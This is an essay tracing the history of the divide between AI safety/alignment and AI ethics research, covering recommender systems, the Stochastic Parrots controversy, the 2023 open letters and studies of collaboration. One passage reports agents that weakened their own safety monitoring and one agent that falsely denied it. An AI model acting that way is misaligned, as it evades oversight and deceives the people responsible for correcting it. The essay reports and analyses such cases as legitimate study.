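Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main argument concerned the robot that knocks over a vase while moving boxes. A human mover whose contract mentioned only boxes would walk round the vase, because she knows that if she broke it a court might make her pay for it, her employer might fire her and other people would blame her. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms. They depend on the circumstances. People might forgive a broken vase if the boxes held equipment that injured patients urgently needed, but perhaps not if the vase was sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought it would be impossible to write all these norms into a machine. They wanted a machine that could predict what a community would condemn and treat that condemnation as a penalty.

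Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield brought institutions into alignment theory. In the cooperative game, the robot had to learn what one person wanted. They said it also had to learn a group's rules, and that these rules could not be reduced to the members' preferences. But a machine that avoids only what its community punishes will discriminate wherever the community tolerates discrimination. Barocas and Selbst had found American law weak on this point, so the institutions that supply what a reward function leaves out may be incomplete too.

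### Choosing principles when people disagree

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, at DeepMind, asked how to choose a standard when people's values differ. Gabriel doubted that the technical problem was separate enough from the choice of values for researchers to solve it first and add the values later, as some hoped. An agent that maximises a reward fits easily with utilitarianism, which favours whatever produces the most happiness. It is harder to make such an agent respect rights, which forbid some actions however much good they would do.

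Gabriel distinguished six things an agent could align with. The differences matter for recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media, video sites and online shops. For example, a woman might type "news" into a video app because she wants to know who won an election. She often watches angry political clips to the end and regrets it later.

| What the app aligns with | What it might do |
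|---|---|
| Her instructions | Show anything with the label "news" |
| Her intentions | Show a report on the election result |
| Her revealed preferences | Show furious clips, because she finishes them |
| Her informed preferences | Show what she would choose if she thought about the morning |
| Her interests | Suggest that she go to sleep |
| Moral values | Also consider the people whom the clips insult |

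The Berkeley methods had relied heavily on revealed preferences, which a machine infers from behaviour. Gabriel objected that people sometimes want things that harm them, or want to harm or control others. People who have had few opportunities may also have learned to want little. If the clinic's group B patients had given up asking for care, a system that learned from their behaviour might infer that they didn't want any. The health-care algorithm failed in a similar way.

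Gabriel preferred moral principles, partly because they can combine several of the other targets. For instance, an app could follow its user's directions unless that would hurt someone. But reasonable people disagree about morality, and even someone who discovered the true theory could not convince everyone else. Gabriel therefore looked for a fair way to choose principles instead of identifying the correct ones.

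One option is to use principles that people with different beliefs already share, such as human rights. However, the rights with the widest support mostly forbid things, so they would give a recommender little guidance about what to show. Another option, from the philosopher John Rawls, is to ask what rules people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thought they would probably want AI to be safe and might want it to benefit the worst-off most. A society could also vote or add up people's preferences, but Kenneth Arrow and later theorists proved that any rule for combining individual rankings must violate at least one mild, reasonable condition.

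None of these procedures gives an engineer a formula to optimise. But Gabriel made it possible to call a system misaligned even when it does exactly what its owner intends. Criticisms of criminal risk scores could then count as alignment research, because they compared an algorithm with a society's own principles of justice. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) made the connection explicit by calling biased algorithms a case of "social value misalignment". They also observed that most technical work on alignment still assumed one person and one agent.

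The writer Brian Christian brought the two histories together for general readers in *The Alignment Problem* (2020). The book covers biased data, fairness and transparency before it turns to reinforcement learning and machines that infer what people want, and it treats problems in all these areas as ways a system can depart from its makers' intentions. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites Christian on the high stakes of automated decisions, and lists cases from criminal justice, health care, welfare and mortgage lending as examples of value misalignment. Calling these cases value misalignment does not settle whose values the system violated, which was the main dispute in most of them.

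### Testing safety vocabulary on real failures

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, then at the AI Now Institute in New York, were less satisfied with the alignment community's terms. They wrote a short workshop paper around 2020, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), and posted it online later. In it, they searched real incidents for three of the problems that Amodei and colleagues had named.

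They began with safe exploration, or how a system can learn by trial and error without doing serious harm, and compared it to testing self-driving cars on public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software did not identify her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did, and it blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

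In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot crashed in Florida after it did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have taken control but did nothing. Investigators concluded that he had relied too much on the automation and that Tesla's checks on whether drivers were paying attention did not work well.

The Uber case is good evidence that safety depends on the company as well as the machine, because managers neglected an existing safeguard. The Tesla case supports the narrower point that the ability to override a system is of little use to a driver who does not expect to need it. The software also failed in both crashes, so better engineering might have saved a life too. Both companies gained data from cars on public roads while other people shared the risk, though neither company wanted a crash.

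Raji and Dobbe chose the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations, as their example of negative side effects. Netflix gave contestants its customers' viewing records with the names removed. Researchers showed how to identify people in the data, and customers sued in 2009. The harm came from the way Netflix developed the algorithm rather than from anything an agent did. Raji and Dobbe made the same point about badly paid workers who label data and about the energy that training uses.

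The Netflix case fits Raji and Dobbe's most serious charge, that safety researchers assume "benevolent designer intent". Netflix stood to gain from better recommendations at the risk of its customers' privacy. Raji and Dobbe doubted that the company would have backed down if American law had not protected video records so strongly. They may be right, but one lawsuit is not enough evidence. Netflix had removed customers' names, so it may have been careless about their privacy rather than indifferent to it.

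The last case was IBM's Watson, which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center spent $62 million trying to turn into an adviser on cancer treatment. Privacy law blocked access to patients' records, so Watson learned from guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help. Raji and Dobbe add that it could not adapt when regulators approved an important new drug in 2018 after a trial with only 55 patients. They say the programme shut down as a result, but the article they cite for the closure is from 2017, so the approval cannot have caused it. Watson is a reasonable example of a poor proxy, a problem safety researchers had already named, and it provides little evidence about designers' motives.

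Only the Netflix case clearly shows a designer whose interests conflicted with other people's. The definition that Raji and Dobbe were criticising supports their charge better than most of their cases do. Amodei and colleagues had defined accidents by what the designer had in mind, so they had no term for harm that the designer expects and accepts.

### Extinction, inequality and accident

Andrus and colleagues thought the communities differed because they had started from different fears. They compared AI safety researchers, who feared extinction, with fair machine learning researchers, who feared inequality, and with researchers in a third field they called human-in-the-loop autonomy. This third group studied how robots, vehicles and power grids can work safely around people, and mainly feared physical accidents. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues,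 2021), a follow-up by four of the five researchers, compared the fields' habits in more detail.

| | AI safety | Fair machine learning | Human-in-the-loop autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main fear | Extinction | Inequality | Accident |
| Time scale | Long-term development of AI | Current and near-term use | Moments in which a machine becomes unstable |
| How researchers agree on risks | Forecasts by technical experts | Debate across disciplines, ideally including the people affected | Certification by industry and regulators |
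| Response to failure | Align the system in advance, or switch it off | Let people contest the system, or refuse to use it | Design the system to fail safely |

Dean and colleagues use self-driving cars to illustrate the difference. In their example, an AI safety researcher might model the whole road and design incentives for everyone on it. A specialist in human-in-the-loop autonomy would calculate every position the cars could reach and steer away from those that end in a crash. A fairness researcher might be more concerned with recording where crashes happen and who is responsible.

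The scheme explains why the fields often misunderstood each other, but it makes AI safety look narrower than it was. Andrus and colleagues said the field studied society only in relation to catastrophes that threatened humanity's survival. Yet Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had written about hiring and social media. Both belonged to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, as did Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who worked on both comparisons. Andrus and colleagues also proposed that graduate students in AI train partly in clinics, as medical and law students do, so that they meet the people their systems will affect before deciding what to model.

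Gilbert also worked with Dobbe and Yonatan Mintz on a more philosophical account of the same problem. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021), which expanded a 2019 version, distinguished uncertainty about norms from indeterminacy. Uncertainty means that a standard exists but the system hasn't learned it yet. Indeterminacy means that the people concerned haven't agreed on a standard, so there is nothing yet to learn. A social media company might be uncertain whether its users dislike swearing, and could find out by asking them. But if the users disagree about whether a bitter political joke counts as abuse, more data will show the disagreement without resolving it.

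Dobbe and colleagues argued that each research tradition relied on one kind of feedback. Alignment researchers learned people's preferences, which works badly when behaviour is hard to observe or when observing it means surveillance. Some critics of technology refused systems outright, but refusal alone may not lead to anything fairer. Fairness researchers measured whether outcomes were equitable, but someone still had to decide what "equitable" meant. Dobbe and colleagues wanted developers to use all three kinds of feedback and to treat dissent as useful information, because an unexpected objection may show that the specification itself is wrong. They offered this as a guide to deliberation. It shows developers when they face a political choice, but a company must still decide which objections to act on.

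### Engagement as the wrong objective

Fairness and alignment researchers could work together on recommender systems. Fairness researchers were interested because the systems already affected billions of people, and alignment researchers were interested because the systems optimised a measurable proxy very hard. The proxy was usually engagement, meaning behaviour such as clicks, replies and viewing time.

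Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, called clickbait one of the earliest recognised cases of misalignment in recommenders. Early systems showed people whatever they were most likely to click, which rewarded exciting headlines over good articles. Companies such as Yahoo and Facebook then began to measure how long people stayed on a page. Later, many companies paid people to label clickbait and trained models to detect it.

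Hadfield-Menell and his four co-authors found that most such repairs follow the same routine. A company notices a problem, names it, finds a way to measure it, and then adjusts the recommendations to reduce it. This can work, but it starts only after harm has appeared, and the repair may create a new problem. For example, optimising for time in the app instead of clicks might reduce clickbait but increase addiction. The company is also most likely to notice problems that affect its own designers and their friends.

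Stray and colleagues looked to alignment research for ways to learn more of what people value from the start. They suggested using established measures of well-being, letting users correct a system as it runs, and asking people whether they were happy with the past month's recommendations. They also wanted the people affected to help set the objective. In one earlier project, the drivers, donors, recipients and staff of a food-donation service each built a model of their own priorities. Each model ranked the options for a delivery, and a voting method called the Borda count combined the rankings, giving an option more points the higher each model ranked it. The project's researchers reported that food was distributed more fairly and that participants thought so too. Identifying everyone with a stake and giving each group a suitable share of the vote would be much harder on a global platform.

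Researchers from alignment, law, journalism and psychology continued this work in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022). *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a proposal to align AI and institutions together, also draws on it.

### Inferring value from behaviour

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) sought a better measure of what users value than engagement. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, presented at FAccT in 2021, they built one for Twitter's notifications. Smitha Milli had worked on inverse reward design, and Moritz Hardt had co-organised the first FAT/ML workshop. Their method draws on both backgrounds. It treats an observed signal as evidence about something hidden, as inverse reward design does, and it requires the designer to say what the hidden thing is and check whether the measure captures it, as in Jacobs and Wallach's work on construct validity.

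Nobody can observe whether a user values a tweet, but users can press a button marked "See less often". Milli and colleagues assumed that nobody presses it for a tweet they value, and used the button as an anchor for interpreting the other signals.

For example, suppose Twitter sends notifications about 1,000 tweets and the designers assume that users value half of them. Users reply to 100 of the tweets and press the button for 50, including one that had received a reply. If people who dislike a tweet are equally likely to press the button whether or not they replied, the 50 are a fair sample of the 500 unwanted tweets. About 2 per cent of the unwanted tweets, or 10, would then have received replies. The other 90 replies went to tweets that users valued, so a tweet that receives a reply has a 90 per cent chance of being valued.

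The same calculation can fail for clicks. Suppose users open 300 of the 1,000 tweets, including 40 of the 50 they reject, because they have to read a tweet before they can judge it. The calculation then implies that users opened 400 unwanted tweets, more than the 300 they opened in total. Milli and colleagues had this problem with their simplest model, which produced so many negative probabilities that they had to set nearly all its results to zero. They solved it by letting the chance of pressing the button depend on whether the user had opened the tweet. In the final model, the probability that a user valued a tweet was 65 per cent if they clicked on it and 93 per cent if they replied to it.

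The correction required an estimate of how often people open tweets they value. Milli and colleagues estimated this by comparing notifications Twitter had sent at random with those its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the algorithm's choices. They warned that if the algorithm had learned to attract clicks, people might click more without valuing the tweets more. The new measure could therefore still partly reflect the old proxy.

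They checked whether their measure's results made sense, for instance whether a reply counted for more than a click. They refused to judge it by whether it raised engagement, since it was supposed to differ from engagement. They recommended further tests, such as comparing the measure with users' answers in surveys and checking whether it depended on a tweet author's race or sex, but did not report any. The measure also covers only what a tweet is worth to the person reading it, who may value a tweet that insults somebody else.

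### What users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for a later study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, which had funding from the Center for Human-Compatible AI. For each participant, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

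The tweets that the ranking chose expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary). They were also more hostile towards political opponents (by 0.24) and left readers feeling worse about those opponents (by 0.17). Participants wanted to see the ranking's tweets only slightly more than the recent ones (by 0.06), and they wanted to see its political tweets less (by 0.18). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when it ranked tweets this way. For political tweets, at least, what people did conflicted with what they said they wanted.

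The study measured reactions to individual tweets, not lasting changes in people's opinions, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Andrew Guess and colleagues changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for up to three months around the 2020 American election and found no significant effect on how hostile users felt towards the other side. Neither study could show what happens over years, as writers learn which posts the ranking promotes.

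Milli and colleagues then ranked the same tweets by what each person had said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mostly by removing tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement, so a platform with a larger pool might get a better result.

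When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, people saw far fewer hostile tweets without seeing more from their own side. The users' answers alone had not produced this result. The researchers had to decide that hostility towards other people should count against a tweet, even when its reader wanted to see it.

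## Public dispute and measured separation, 2021 to 2026

In March 2021, Milli and colleagues presented their measure of value at the FAccT conference, which also published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a critique of large language models. Its authors included Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's ethical AI team. Over the next three years, they became the best-known critics of AI safety.

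### From language models to effective altruism

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that training large models uses a lot of energy, and that text collected from the web over-represents dominant views and is too large to document properly. It also argued that researchers were mistaking high test scores for understanding. According to the paper, a language model strings words together from patterns in its training text, much as a parrot repeats sounds, and readers supply the meaning.

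The paper criticized the use of test scores as a proxy, but most of it was about what companies chose to build. Bender later wrote on Twitter that its warnings were about oppression, the concentration of power in a few people's hands, and damage to the environment and the supply of reliable information, and had never been about AI becoming too powerful.

Google objected to the paper before it appeared. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes a November 2020 video meeting at which an executive told Gebru to retract the paper or take her name off it. Gebru left within days. Google said she had resigned, but she said she had been fired. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. Bender's slides for a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2022), list three collaborators whose names are not on the published paper.

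Piper (2022) described the divide in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, published in August on the news site Vox. In Piper's account, ethics researchers worked on problems such as a system that gives women lower credit limits than equally qualified men. Alignment researchers worried that existing methods of training and oversight would stop working as systems became more powerful, and that people would hand over the future to machines whose goals they did not understand. Piper thought the two groups often worked on similar problems. One reader on the alignment side replied that the problems were too different for the fields to have much in common.

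Piper's account was friendly to both sides, but it traced discrimination mainly to biased training data. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, an essay published in *Wired* that November, Gebru (2022) instead blamed effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good and that had made preventing AI catastrophe one of its main causes. She wrote that this mostly white and male movement was driving AI research and "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems". She relied largely on evidence about funding, pointing out that some of the same wealthy donors had supported both safety research and the companies building the largest models.

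A shared donor does not prove that the research served the donor's business, and a defender of the movement replied that Gebru was wrong to think financial interests had captured it. Gebru also praised an alternative, Te Hiku Media, where the people who supplied the data decided what it was for. Te Hiku Media builds tools for the Māori language under a licence that ensures Māori people benefit first from their data.

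### Two public letters

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Developers and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduces the letter. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it.

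The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", but its authors rejected the letter within days. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell objected that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and promoted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters. She called ignoring present harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major then published a joint reply. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google, argues that AI's harms are already happening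 and come from people and companies, so regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. Axbom (2023) quotes the reply at length, including their dismay that so many computing professionals had signed a letter from an organisation with a "longtermist" outlook, which gives great weight to the distant future.

In May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research had helped make modern neural networks possible (Goudarzi, 2023). Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) pointed out that the leaders of the largest AI companies had not signed the March letter. Unlike that letter, which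 called on them to stop something, the May statement called for no specific action from them.

### Whose warnings counted

Hinton had left Google at the start of May so that he could speak freely about AI. A CNN interviewer asked him about the criticisms Gebru had made while she still worked there. West Hawaii Today (2023) quotes him as saying that her group's concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. He added that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving a company.

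Mitchell told Fortune (2023) she was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade of influence at Google, especially after the company removed Gebru. Meredith Whittaker, another former Google employee who had criticised the company, told Fast Company that the earliest and most concrete warnings had generally come from women, particularly women of colour, and that people had found them easy to ignore. Part of the disagreement was about the word "existential", which Hinton used for threats to humanity as a whole. Ethics researchers also use it for threats to the existence of a particular person or community, such as the loss of benefits that someone lives on.

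Hinton later gave Lorena O'Neil a fuller answer for *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (Rolling Stone India, 2023). He still considered replacement by smarter machines the more serious threat, but said that bias and discrimination were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently".

Some people in the alignment community had gone further than Hinton. In the blog post *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson, a computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, described an "Orthodox" view that a few elite engineers would decide humanity's fate within a decade or two, and that climate change and the future of American democracy hardly mattered by comparison. A biased hiring tool would presumably matter no more than those did. Aaronson preferred a "Reform" view, in which AI is one serious danger among several, and thought many working safety researchers agreed.

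In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (2024), Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas collected each side's complaints about the other. People in alignment had called discrimination a "pet issue" and compared work on it to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. They complained that ethics researchers answered them with labels such as "alarmism" and "pseudo-religious", and dismissed language models as "spicy autocorrect". Bristow and colleagues presented these as stereotypes and pointed out that both groups support many of the same regulations.

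### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed the criticism of effective altruism in a 2024 paper. They grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism, cosmism, effective altruism and longtermism. At an event recorded in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they explained that people such as Bostrom had ties to so many of these movements that listing them each time had become unmanageable. Gebru was mainly interested in the link to eugenics. The paper argued that the movement to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task, had inherited eugenicists' ideas about human worth.

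Alignment researchers objected that the acronym groups together people who disagree, and that an argument about catastrophe can be sound whatever else its supporters believe. The second objection is logically correct, because a movement's history may explain which dangers its members notice but does not show how likely those dangers are. Bristow and colleagues add that Gebru and Torres were uncertain how many AI developers hold these beliefs.

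The paper's technical argument does not depend on the history. Engineers test a bridge against the loads it has to carry. Gebru and Torres argued that nobody can test an AGI this way because nobody has defined what it is for, and they urged researchers to build systems for specific tasks instead. Soares and others at MIRI started from a similar premise but concluded that researchers needed to find a way around the problem before someone built an AGI. By 2023 Yudkowsky wanted governments to stop anyone from building one, so on this point he was closer to Gebru than to the companies that had signed the extinction statement.

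These arguments often combined three claims that each need different evidence: that talk of future risk distracts from present harm, that the capability people fear does not exist, and that blaming a machine's objective draws attention away from the people who chose it.

### Whether future risk distracts

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), a Swedish mathematician whose sympathies are mostly with AI safety, examined the charge that one field draws attention away from the other. He had expected each side to accuse the other of this, but he found that nearly all the calls for the other side to step back came from ethics researchers.

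The charge assumes that attention is limited. For example, newspapers might publish 100 articles a month about the dangers of AI, 20 on extinction and 80 on discrimination and similar harms. If the total stays at 100 and the number on extinction rises to 50, the other harms will get only 50. But if alarm about extinction draws more reporters to the subject and the total rises to 150, the other harms will get 100. Häggström argued that only evidence could show which happens.

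Häggström cites two early studies. Grunewald tracked several measures of attention and resources after the 2023 letters and found that AI ethics apparently gained a good deal during the rest of that year, though the rapid spread of ChatGPT could explain the gain. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first read about AI safety gave more support to work on ethical problems.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim on a larger scale in a study published in 2025. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

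The survey is strong evidence against the idea that the public can worry about only one kind of harm. It is weaker evidence about competition for grants, jobs and legislators' time, which are limited and which ethics researchers had also complained about. They said the alignment field had been better at recruiting students and placing sympathetic people in government. An essay in the magazine *Noema*, which Slashdot excerpted in December 2025 in *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, argued that superintelligence had become prominent because a well-funded movement gave the idea money and access to power. To test that claim, someone would have to trace what funders and officials would otherwise have done, which a survey taken just after people read a headline cannot show.

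### Whether the capability is absent

In 2022, Raji and colleagues called fears of losing control "extremely premature". Whittaker later called extinction by AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, has since written that companies presented AGI as the next step after language models with little proof of how large that step would be.

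Part of this claim has since proved wrong. By late 2026, AI agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, had dismissed worries about GPT-2, a 2019 language model. He was right that it was harmless, but only because it was so incompetent, and in 2025 he conceded that the people who worried about what later models might do had been right.

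Great ability at mathematics does not show that a system will resist its operators, so the disagreement about loss of control is not over, but there is now evidence from real systems. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken their own safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence, and it was a long way from a takeover. Still, it is difficult to call concern about the problem premature now that a developer has had to investigate examples of it.

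The stronger models do not refute the rest of "Stochastic Parrots". Its warnings about energy, undocumented data and the power of a few companies did not depend on the models being weak, and more capable models could make all three problems worse. Critics with lasting complaints weakened their case when they based it on the models' incompetence, which was temporary.

### Whether the objective hides its author

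The third claim appears most clearly in the joint reply to the pause letter: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." Saying that a health-care algorithm optimised the wrong thing leaves out the manufacturer that chose to predict cost, the actuaries who judged such products by how well they predicted it, and the hospitals that bought them. Raji and Dobbe had made a similar complaint about the word "accident".

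The charge fits the extinction statement better than the pause letter. The statement referred to a risk "from AI" without saying who was creating it, and some of the people who signed it ran the companies doing so. The pause letter called on the laboratories to act and said that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. According to Bristow and colleagues, talk of extinction can benefit a company by making its product sound powerful, attracting investors and staff, and possibly leading to rules that burden smaller competitors. These incentives are a reason to examine what executives say about risk, but they do not show that it is false.

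Knowing who chose an objective is also not enough to write a better one. OpenAI was open about having chosen the boat's score, and it still had to find another way to teach the boat to race. In CoinRun, nobody had chosen the goal that the agent learned to pursue, though someone would still be responsible for releasing such a system. A full account of a harmful system needs both an explanation of why its objective failed and a judgment about who should be held responsible.

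### Who works with whom

Aaronson said in 2022 that the two communities "despise each other". In a study published in 2025, Roytburg and Miller measured how far apart they were in practice. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, and used a language model to remove the irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers. They counted an author as mixed if that author had used terms from both lists.

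Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp. That seems hard to reconcile with their finding that 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers were mixed, since mixed authors belong to neither camp. They do not explain how the measure treats these authors, but their other figures give a strong clue. Of safety authors' links, 73.5 per cent were with other safety authors, and of ethics authors' links, 68.2 per cent were with other ethics authors.

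If there are 100 links between pairs of safety authors, the first percentage implies about 36 links between the camps, and the second then implies about 77 links between pairs of ethics authors. Links within a camp would therefore make up 177 of 213, or 83.1 per cent. The figures work out exactly without a third category, so the calculation apparently either left out links to mixed authors or assigned each of those authors to one side.

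Leaving out links that involve a mixed author could change the result a lot. If a network had 100 links inside the camps, 20 between them and 120 that involved a mixed author, the measure would be 83 per cent, but only 42 per cent of all links would be inside a camp. The 83.1 per cent figure therefore shows that authors who clearly belong to one camp mostly work within it, not that four-fifths of all collaboration in the field happens inside a camp.

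Roytburg and Miller also found that a few people connect the camps. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and they state in their abstract that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of these connections. In their detailed results, however, the figure is for authors, with the best-connected 5 per cent lying on 88.1 per cent of the chains. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. The difference is statistically significant but small, so most of the concentration arises because a few people write with very many others, as they do in many fields.

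The distances between researchers also show a less clear-cut divide than the paper's word "schism" suggests. Chains of at most five co-author links connected 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher. That was below the 21.5 per cent expected if the labels were assigned at random, but above the 15.0 per cent for pairs of ethics researchers, who were sparsely connected even to each other.

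The choice of keywords affects all these results. The study counted "explainability" as a safety term and "transparency" as an ethics term, although either term could reasonably describe Caruana's and Lipton's work. The study also left out preprints and blog posts, where alignment researchers publish much of their work.

### Who discusses whom

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the content of papers because two people can write a paper together without comparing their fields. The 2026 version of their study covers 3,555 papers. The 1,775 ethics papers are the full proceedings of FAccT and AIES since 2018. The 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

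They had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engages with the other field's positions and how far it combines the two fields' ideas. A score of 3 or 4 counted as high. Papers that scored high only on engagement are classed as confrontational, those high only on combining ideas as "coexistence", those high on both as bridging, and the rest as disengaged. The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text was unavailable.

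| Type of paper | Number | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengaged | 3,373 | 95.97% | 94.81% |
| Coexistence | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Bridging | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Confrontational | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Overall, 95.4 per cent of papers were disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but the scores cannot show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper on skin-cancer software that works badly on dark skin would count as disengaged, though it has no particular reason to mention superintelligence. The figure does show that the public quarrel took up very little of the research literature.

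Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, which supports Häggström's impression that the dispute was lopsided. But the counts are small, with 26 confrontational ethics papers and 6 confrontational safety papers. Forty per cent of safety papers mentioned the other field, compared with 25 per cent of ethics papers, though most of these mentions were superficial. A polite citation counts as less hostile than an argument, but it may involve less thought about the other side's views.

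The fields met most directly on value alignment. Moral reasoning was discussed as a remedy in about 31 per cent of bridging papers and the same share of confrontational papers, compared with 10 per cent of disengaged papers. Reward modelling appeared in 25 per cent of bridging papers, 37.5 per cent of confrontational papers and 10 per cent of disengaged papers. The bridging papers typically used a safety method, such as a learned reward, to address an ethical question, such as whose values a system should follow. The confrontational papers expressed doubt that anyone could combine conflicting values into one target. Both groups therefore returned to the assumption of a single true reward, which earlier alignment theory had mostly left unquestioned.

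A fifth of disengaged papers included technical work on robustness, meaning how well a system withstands attacks and unusual inputs, but none of the bridging or confrontational papers did. Papers that engaged with the other field cited discrimination as a harm more often than disengaged papers did, but proposed methods to reduce it less often. Both of these differences could be due to chance.

The classification is uncertain because it depends on a model's judgment. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Initial agreement was fairly low, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas. They then read the model's explanations where they disagreed and changed their own scores when they found its explanations persuasive. Agreement rose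 to 0.68 and 0.62, but their revised scores were no longer independent of the model's.

The researchers checked every paper that the model first put in one of the three rare groups, but only 100 of the roughly 3,360 it called disengaged. If the model had mislabelled 2 per cent of those 3,360, it would have missed about 67 papers, more than the total number of bridging papers it found. The 95.4 per cent figure would barely change, but the comparisons among the rare groups might. The study also leaves out social media and forums such as LessWrong, where much of the dispute took place.

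### What researchers say about each other's methods

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked researchers for their views, which neither of the previous two studies did. For *Studying People to Study AI*, they surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 of them to learn why a field that aims to protect people so rarely studies people directly, through experiments, interviews or fieldwork.

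Bo and colleagues asked survey participants to rate four possible harms, including biased decisions and human extinction. Participants rated both as high risks and biased decisions as the more immediate. Technical and sociotechnical researchers did not differ significantly on how serious the harms were, even though the public dispute would suggest a division. But Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, which the fiercest critics on either side may have had little reason to attend.

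The clearer differences were about evidence. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others, and they had a weaker preference for studying people over using methods such as automated tests. For serious, immediate harms, this preference was an estimated little over half as strong as it was among sociotechnical researchers. One technical interviewee thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. Another, who worked in industry, complained that colleagues were obsessed with single scores and would declare an arbitrary scale "the metric for goodness", a complaint close to what Jacobs and Wallach had said about measurement.

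Researchers in every discipline wanted to do more studies with people, and they named lack of time and money as the largest obstacles. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another designed a study of how people work with AI that would have cost about $300,000, but had to abandon it after losing a grant.

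## Whose preferences: human feedback brings both communities to language models, 2022 to 2026

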